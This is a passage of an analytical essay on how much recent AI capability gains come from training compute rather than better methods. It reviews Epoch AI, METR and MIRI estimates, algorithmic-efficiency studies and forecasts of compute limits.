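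Company spending is easier to observe. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These sums also cover experiments and serving users, so they do not show how much went into any one model.

### Points on an index, hours on a clock

The capability record is more complete, since anyone with access to a model can test its capabilities. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that had the highest ECI score at release. Among models without reasoning training, the frontier rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at 6 points a year. Among reasoning models, it rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, at 14 points a year.

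These two groups overlap by less than six months, so the figures mostly compare an earlier period with a later one. They don't show how fast models without reasoning would have improved after early 2025, when the best developers stopped making them. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress across the whole frontier sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. It dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, but warned that the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The speed-up seems well supported, but its date is too uncertain to identify reasoning as the cause.

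The later line has passed one small test. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026. Extended to 3 September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, it predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162 to 171. Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

METR's time horizon has risen even more sharply. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

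Part of that speed came from changing the test. When METR moved to a new set of tasks, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 to 3.6 without any change in the models. METR notes that the new doubling time is still within the old estimate's interval.

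The horizons are much less certain than the rate at which they double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that lengthens or shortens all the human times by the same factor moves the whole curve up or down without changing its steepness. The steepness would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short, and recent models' true horizons would be longer than reported. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

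METR's test had too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. The limit of about 16 hours on reliable measurement applies only to that set of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a new set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

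In the same update, models did much worse on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises one exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. This supports Witkin's older complaint, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks all have answers a computer can score, rarely punish mistakes and involve no other people or agents. He also considers the group of human testers too small and unrepresentative.

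OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of its staff's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. On real research work, agents therefore succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person a few hours, compared with tasks that take about a week on METR's tests.

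Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the charts predicted. At lower success rates, the agents improved faster. They did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months (assuming that researchers handed over similar kinds of tasks throughout). Naam is probably right that the benchmarks overstate the level of ability in real work, but the case that they overstate its growth is weaker.

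### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Capability does not simply follow training compute. In 2025, OpenAI released two models, the smaller of which outperformed the larger.

OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more compute for each numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a large pre-trained model without reasoning training. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 8 points above the latest version of GPT-4o. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a line built to be fast and cheap, had reached 135.8 three weeks earlier, and OpenAI's own o1 had reached 142.7 in December 2024. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and commentators took this as a sign that scaling had stopped working.

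GPT-5 followed in August and scored 150. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

Epoch AI explains that developers used to give most language models about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in all later stages, together known as post-training. Then, around September 2024, researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. For a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, tripling post-training adds $4 million to the cost, while tripling pre-training adds $400 million.

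Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million, still spend $2 million on the rest of training, and get an equally good model for about a ninth of the total price. These amounts are illustrative, and Epoch AI says that its estimate rests on limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

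OpenAI could have built a better model still by applying the new training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that it lacked the time. A larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, the techniques needed many trial runs, and good practice problems take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered.

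OpenAI was also short of chips. It had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate. A pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to continue the old pattern, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He said that using about half the company's chips on one run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for experiments and customers.

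In 2025, OpenAI had a cheaper way to get the improvement a larger training run would have given, and it used that method for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore isn't evidence that larger training runs had stopped helping.

### Has the compute moved?

A shift in the link between compute and capability, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, only partly explains OpenAI's higher score. If OpenAI had only moved compute from one stage to the other, total compute would have stayed the same, but it probably fell while the score rose by 12 points. Researchers had found a better method, so each operation of reinforcement learning improved capability more than an operation of pre-training did. In measures of effective compute, this counts as algorithmic progress.

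Compute and capability are also weakly linked in other models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI's o3 was one of them, and it scored 147 on the ECI against GPT-4's 126. Grok 4, released three months after o3, also scored 147, though it used about 24 times GPT-4's compute and so at least eight times o3's. Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked the improved methods its competitors had developed.

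The link between compute and capability looks stronger if we count all the compute a company uses for research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Much of it went into the experiments that made GPT-5's smaller final run possible. It is also unclear which compute to count toward a given model. If a large model generates training text for a small one, the large model's training compute could reasonably be added to the small one's total.

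Like Ord, Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to stop yielding unusually large gains for the compute it used once it took up a large share of the budget. It thought the rapid growth in post-training compute could last little more than a year, and therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. If "largest-ever training run" refers to compute, the prediction came true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

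The return to larger runs has not brought a jump in capability. Astra's score of 166 is almost exactly on the earlier trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had noticed something similar a year before. He had thought that scaled-up reinforcement learning and larger training runs might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but he saw progress perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Larger runs may now be necessary to keep capability on trend, but nobody outside the companies can check this without knowing how a smaller Astra would have scored.

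### Why the two records will always match

Training compute grows fivefold a year, which is 0.7 factors of ten. The ECI frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. If both trends held exactly, we could eliminate time from the two equations and get a precise relationship:

ECI = constant + 20 × log₁₀(compute)

The correlation between compute and capability would be perfect even if compute had no effect on capability. Anything else that grows exponentially, such as Anthropic's spending, would correlate with capability equally well. A graph of capability against compute may therefore show only that both increased, even if it looks like a law of nature.

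The influence probably also runs in both directions. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys the compute for the next model.

Changes in the pace of capability gains are more informative than the overall trend. The same calculation gives about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute before reasoning models (6 / 0.7), and 20 afterwards. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, something else must have caused the faster gains. If the best models' compute grew more slowly than that, other factors must explain even more of the speedup.

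Comparisons within one family of models are better evidence than the frontier record that compute itself matters, because they hold the developer, date and general method constant, which the frontier record never does. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on the same amount of text and released them on the same day. The 70-billion-parameter version took ten times as much compute as the 7-billion-parameter version and scored 114 on the ECI, compared with 98 for the smaller model. In the Llama 3.1 family, about 50 times as much compute raised the score from 115 to 129, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. The intervals on the smaller models' scores are wide, and the gain per tenfold increase differs by nearly a factor of two between the families, so these comparisons don't give a usable rate.

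METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are not fully independent measures of capability. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, and presented this as consistent with the acceleration in the ECI. But both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. Some of the acceleration in both could therefore come from developers learning to train for what the tests measure.

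## How much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Researchers can separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements over the same period in two ways. One is to collect hundreds of models of different sizes, dates and makers, and estimate statistically how much each difference contributed to the scores. The other is to train small models with and without a particular method and measure how much compute the method saves. The statistical studies cover models that people use, but they rely on poorer data than the experiments, which have so far been run on models too small to be useful.

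### The source of "three times a year"

Ord assumed that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, are the usual source for this figure. They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of newspaper text. They then took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and replaced the number of parameters *N* and tokens *D* with "effective" amounts that grow every year:

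*N*ₑ = *N* × e^(*g*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*ₑ = *D* × e^(*h*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y* is the year of publication, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *g* and *h* are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. A model from 2020 therefore behaves like a larger model from 2015 that was trained on more text. Since training compute is roughly 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. In the preferred fit, better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, which is growth of about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time was about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Growth in physical compute contributed even more than better methods to the improvement over the period.

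The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. If the developers with the best methods also trained the largest models, the fit attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates the rate of progress. If small laboratories had the better methods, the fit overestimates it. Epoch AI, in a newsletter by one of the study's researchers, accepts that progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated for this reason. It also gives a wider interval from updated data, 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

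The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which methods change the exponents instead, and these predicted results held back for testing almost as well. So their data can't show whether the savings depend on scale, which matters a great deal for what happens when compute stops growing.

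### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow developers to differ. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each one's training compute *C* and its score *y* on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after a correction for guessing. They fitted this equation:

ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* log₁₀(*C*) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

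The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures methods that the industry shares at a given time, the developer effect captures each company's advantage (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the model effect is whatever remains.

The fitted *β* is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or 2.2. A model that scored 50% would score 69%, and one that scored 90% would score 95%. The other effects can also be converted into compute. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692, measured against the period up to September 2023. Dividing by *β* gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a developer in the early period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

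The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho's figure from different models and a different test. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so on these estimates none of the gain came after the middle of 2024. The figure also changes a lot with the choice of models. For the main developers alone, the same conversion gives about 1.7-fold for the smaller half of their models and about 50-fold for the larger half. Larger savings in larger models would be an important result, but with only 61 models in each half, the difference could easily be noise.

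Mertens and colleagues then break down two changes. The first is the rise in the best score, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second is the fall in the size of the smallest main-developer model scoring at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The entries are changes in log-odds.

| Source of change | Best model | Smallest model at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
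| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement at the frontier. It rose about 5,000-fold, while the shared gain in efficiency was 7.5-fold. The total improvement was smaller than compute's contribution because GPT-4.5's model effect was lower than Llama 2's. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the best model's performance to compute in the first period and 88% in the last, which they summarise as 80–90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without better access to compute than its rivals.

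Below the frontier, methods matter much more. The smallest model to reach a score of 15% used a fiftieth of the compute of the first model to do so, and scored slightly higher. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half was specific to individual models. Even after controlling for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

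### How firm is the frontier result?

The factor of 5,000 depends on GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has not published that model's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from estimates on LifeArchitect.ai. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI lists. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much as Grok 4, compute would have grown about 600-fold, and compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, which would still be by far the largest.

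Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which left V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the best model. They again found that compute was the main cause. But they calculated compute as 6*ND*, which gave V3 about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimate for a later version of the same model is 3.8 × 10²⁴. The figures probably differ because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its network. A formula that counts every parameter greatly overstates the compute used to train such a model.

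With Epoch AI's figure, compute would have risen only about fivefold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek V3. At the fitted slope, that accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds, less than a third. The exact share means little because a full recount would also change the slope. The published breakdown for this check is also hard to rely on because its parts don't add up to the total. Still, the check can't confirm that compute dominates if it counts a method for saving compute as extra compute.

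The design also has narrower limits. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because their data did not include the compute spent on long answers. Adding the ten excluded models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though compute remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before most of the gains from reinforcement learning. 770 of the entries are versions of 211 base models, so the data cover fewer separate training runs than entries. A second test, of difficult mathematics problems, gave similar results, with a shared gain of 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

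### Why catching up looks so much faster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a far higher estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025.

MIRI measured capability with Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks, and divided it into levels five points apart. For each level, it listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a level fell 16-fold a year in the median fit, and about 60-fold in an average weighted toward the levels with better data.

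Mertens's data show why this rate is so much higher than threefold. The 50-fold saving at the 15% level took at most 26 months, which is at least sixfold a year. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the saving was about 8,000-fold, or at least 60-fold a year. The same dataset gives 3.5-fold a year for methods that the industry shares. The 60-fold figure is higher because it compares the first model to reach a level, which was seldom efficient, with the most efficient model anyone made later. It therefore combines shared progress with the best developer's own methods and the luck of its best model.

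Unlike leaders, followers also know that the result is possible, and they can train on text that the leader's model produces. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with 3% of the training compute. Distillation saves the follower compute, but only if someone has already trained the larger model.

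The catch-up rate therefore measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Progress at the frontier is the capability that better methods add for a developer with nobody to copy, which MIRI doesn't claim to measure. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have worked with amounts of compute that nobody tried them with.

The catch-up rate is uncertain. In MIRI's analysis, the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by between twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the level. The steepest decline began with Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute, and a more efficient model from Anthropic reached the same level about a week later, too soon for new discoveries to explain the difference. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release, which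 would imply a 244-million-fold (5¹²) decline a year. Data errors also have a larger effect on these estimates because the method always picks the model with the least compute. An early version of MIRI's analysis gave 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute figures for a few models.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that models like Grok 3 drove the result. When MIRI removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. Shah then withdrew that objection. He still considered the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and because newer models reason for longer before answering, but he agreed that threefold was too low for catching up. MIRI's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Epoch AI guesses tenfold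 a year for progress in methods and data generally, including later training stages, with an interval from twofold to 50-fold.

### Testing methods one at a time

Experiments directly measure how much compute a new method saves. The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs. Hernandez and Brown's saving on AlexNet is equivalent to a CEG of 44.

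Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sort methods by whether the proportion of compute they save changes with scale. A compute-independent method saves a similar proportion at every size, while a compute-dependent one gives most of its benefit in large models and may harm small ones. They class the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, as compute-dependent. Earlier designs processed text one token at a time. A transformer compares all the tokens at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel but carries a high overhead in a small model.

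Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, using figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture. On English-to-French translation, the basic version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, compared with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for the best single rival, a ratio of about 23. A larger version took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, compared with 1.2 × 10²¹ for a combination of several older models with similar results, a ratio of about 52. The upper figure probably overstates the gain, because combining models uses a lot of compute for a small improvement.

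Their own experiments used nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models, at two model sizes. Compute-independent methods together gave gains of up to 3.5-fold. Compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones roughly level with the baseline. This fits the proposed division, but the experiments showed no gain from compute-dependent methods, so the evidence for their large benefits still comes from other teams' published results.

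Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran a more detailed version of the same test. They started from Ho's result, which implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If so, it should be possible to name the improvements and add them up.

They ran an ablation on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring the extra compute needed to reach a fixed loss. The newer method for encoding word order gave a CEG of 1.44, and a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) gave 1.67. Changing where the network rescales its internal signals gave 1.87, the largest gain. Different schedules for the size of the updates made less than a 5% difference.

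Multiplying all the individual gains, together with the step from the older network design to the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete old and new systems, they found only a 7.9-fold gain. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They compare measuring gains individually to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much engines have improved.

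Estimates from other research put the gains at about twofold from mixture-of-experts designs, threefold from better datasets and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these in brings the total for the identified improvements to about 76-fold, which is about 290 times smaller than Ho's 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues propose that most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading design before transformers, at a range of sizes. For both, the reducible loss followed a power law in compute, but the exponent was −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer. When they removed the post-2017 improvements from the transformer, its exponent changed only slightly, to −0.089.

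A different exponent means that no single CEG can describe the change. Two models have the same reducible loss when

*A* × *C*₁^(−0.067) = *B* × *C*₂^(−0.093)

where *C*₁ is the LSTM's compute, *C*₂ the transformer's, and *A* and *B* are constants. Solving for the ratio gives a CEG, *C*₁/*C*₂, that is proportional to *C*₂^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*₂^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at the lower loss of 2.5. Extended to the scale of models in 2017, the curves give 77-fold, slightly more than the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attribute to the same change.

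The other change whose value depended on scale was the move from Kaplan's advice on model size and data to Hoffmann's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that value from Hoffmann's formula. The two approaches perform most alike near the model sizes that Kaplan's team tested, but Kaplan's falls further behind as models grow.

Extending everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives the following gains over an LSTM:

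| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's recipe | 352× |
| Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7× |
| Gains that do not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The reconstruction comes to about 2.1-fold a year and leaves a gap of only 6.5-fold to Ho's figure. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, methods improved perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in the same time. If this is right, the developers with the largest budgets have gained far more from better methods than small developers have, which also makes it easier for big spenders to keep their lead.

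The estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters and used around 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger, so a slight error in the exponents produces a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the fit correct at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. They also point out that researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might reduce the transformer's advantage.

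The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows over the tested range seems fairly strong, and translation results at much larger scale suggest a gain of about the expected size. The 88% figure is less certain because it requires the trend to continue for nearly five more orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in released models by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The effect was about 25% stronger in the last period than in the first, but the margin of error was larger than the difference. Almost all of their models were transformers, so the test could only have detected newer methods whose advantage also grows with scale.

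### Progress since when?

When the savings from a better method depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same design but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's methods would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the models grow. The gain over an ordinary transformer is twofold every year, so by that comparison the rate of improvement is zero.

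Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), uses this to explain much of Ho's eight-month doubling. He estimates that, apart from the transformer and Hoffmann's correction, changes to the core learning method have improved compute efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. In his view, developers made one very good switch, to the transformer, and its benefit grew as they added compute. If so, a forecaster who treats "threefold a year" as the rate at which researchers find new ideas would count some of the growth in compute twice.

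Comparing transformers with LSTMs is still the right way to explain how far the field has come since 2012, because the same compute would have achieved much less without the transformer. But the comparison is a poor guide to the next few years, because developers have already switched, and more compute now brings them only the gains from scaling up a transformer.

### What the experiments leave out

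Gundlach and colleagues tested network designs and training procedures. They ran no experiments on datasets, because a model's loss depends on the text it predicts, which makes losses on different texts hard to compare. Yet companies spend billions of dollars on data, including text written by hired experts, practice problems for reinforcement learning, and material that other models generate. In Mertens's regression, Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as small developers, an advantage that could come from data as easily as from a secret algorithm. Microsoft's Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of what synthetic text can do, may help explain the gap.

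Byrnes works through an example in which data probably mattered most. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on compute to train GPT-2. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source system, matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better text. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material. The example shows that substantial savings are possible without any increase in model capability or budget.

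Later training stages are missing too. Epoch AI lists 5-fold to 30-fold gains for individual post-training techniques, besides the roughly tenfold saving from reasoning training. Some improvements can't be expressed as an amount of compute. For example, a model that can handle images has an ability that a text-only model would not acquire from any amount of extra text training.

Epoch AI observes that capability rose over the year before its review while training compute hardly grew. Better data could also explain this rise, whereas methods that help only through larger training runs cannot. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is the clearest example.

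### If compute growth slowed

Training compute grows fivefold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, however fast training compute grows, then effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If a chip shortage stopped the growth in training compute, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. But if methods improve only because bigger models get more out of them, progress from methods would slow along with the growth in training compute. The table gives the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, as a share of its present pace.

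| Growth in training compute | Savings independent of scale | Savings only from scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 100% | 100% |
| 2× a year | 66% | 43% |
| None | 41% | 0% |

Models that project a slowdown in capability differ partly for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues lean towards the right-hand column and warn that the exponential growth in AI capabilities may be "more brittle than commonly assumed". Sanderson and colleagues stress that limits on hardware would not stop every gain, because compute-independent methods also work on small compute budgets. They point to DeepSeek V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on better chips and had comparable or lower scores. DeepSeek trained its model under American restrictions on chip exports to China.

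Neither column is realistic. The zero at the bottom right is too low, at least for a few years, given the gains from data, post-training and DeepSeek's engineering. But the 41% is probably too high, because Ho's threefold rate includes savings that came from growth in compute.

A shortage of compute would also make new methods harder to find. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that worked in small models and failed in large ones. Missing ideas that prove useful only in large models may be a worse problem. Researchers would have rejected the compute-dependent methods if they had tested them only on Sanderson's smaller models. A developer who can't run large experiments may never learn which ideas were worth keeping. For the same reason, Epoch AI's writer has become more doubtful that AI systems doing AI research could set off an explosive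 rise in capability without much more training compute, though he doesn't rule it out. Data may be the exception, if better practice problems can improve a model without a larger training run.

Gains at MIRI's rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year would not keep the frontier advancing either, because much of that speed comes from learning from a stronger model, and the developer of the strongest model has none to learn from. Followers could still make existing capabilities cheaper to train after the leaders had stopped advancing, and prices for users could keep falling.

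## How long training compute can keep growing

OpenAI and Garfinkel disagreed mainly about how many more times training compute could double. Forecasters have often expected the doubling to stop soon. Two of them explained their reasoning in enough detail to show where it went wrong.

### Carey's forecast and CSET's

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when the largest AI experiment would cost more than anyone could pay. He started from OpenAI's finding that the largest experiments grew about tenfold a year, and assumed the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that the largest experiment at the time, DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero, cost about $10 million.

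He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and the American government $200 billion. The larger sum was 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project had taken. On these assumptions, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in five to six. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last at most ten years.

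Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report for CSET, extended the same trend and calculated that a single training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026 if compute prices stayed constant, or by May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. They also estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. On that estimate, by the end of 2025 one model would need all the chips in all data centres for three years. Even a tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year, because demand grew about tenfold each year.

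The old trend did end. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. By July 2025, seven years after Carey wrote, his growth rate would have multiplied that by 17 million. Grok 4, released that month, used only about 3,000 times as much. (AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its date, so growth across leading models was faster than this comparison suggests.)

Both forecasts were right that training compute couldn't keep growing tenfold a year, and Carey claimed little more than that. CSET also expected progress to depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, but its own figures left a lot of room for compute to keep growing at a slower rate. Lohn and Musser estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost just over $2 billion and occupy 0.2% of one year's chip production for a year. The limits seemed close only because the assumed growth was so fast. A limit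 eight years away at CSET's rate would be twelve years away if compute grew fivefold a year.

Spending also rose further than Carey had thought likely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The $50 billion covers all of OpenAI's work, but it is two and a half times Carey's limit for a company's largest experiment.

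### A projection for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That growth would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, as far beyond GPT-4 in scale as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. The study estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
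| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

It concluded that the 2030 run was probably feasible and that power would be the first limit, followed by chips. It mostly did not address whether anyone would pay for such a run.

The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so fourfold growth a year would bring the figure to about 9 × 10²⁶ by September 2026. If GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips ran at a third of their peak speed, they would have needed about 130 days to reach that total. Astra could therefore match the study's projection, even though it is probably well below the trend of fivefold growth a year from GPT-4.

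### Electric power and building time

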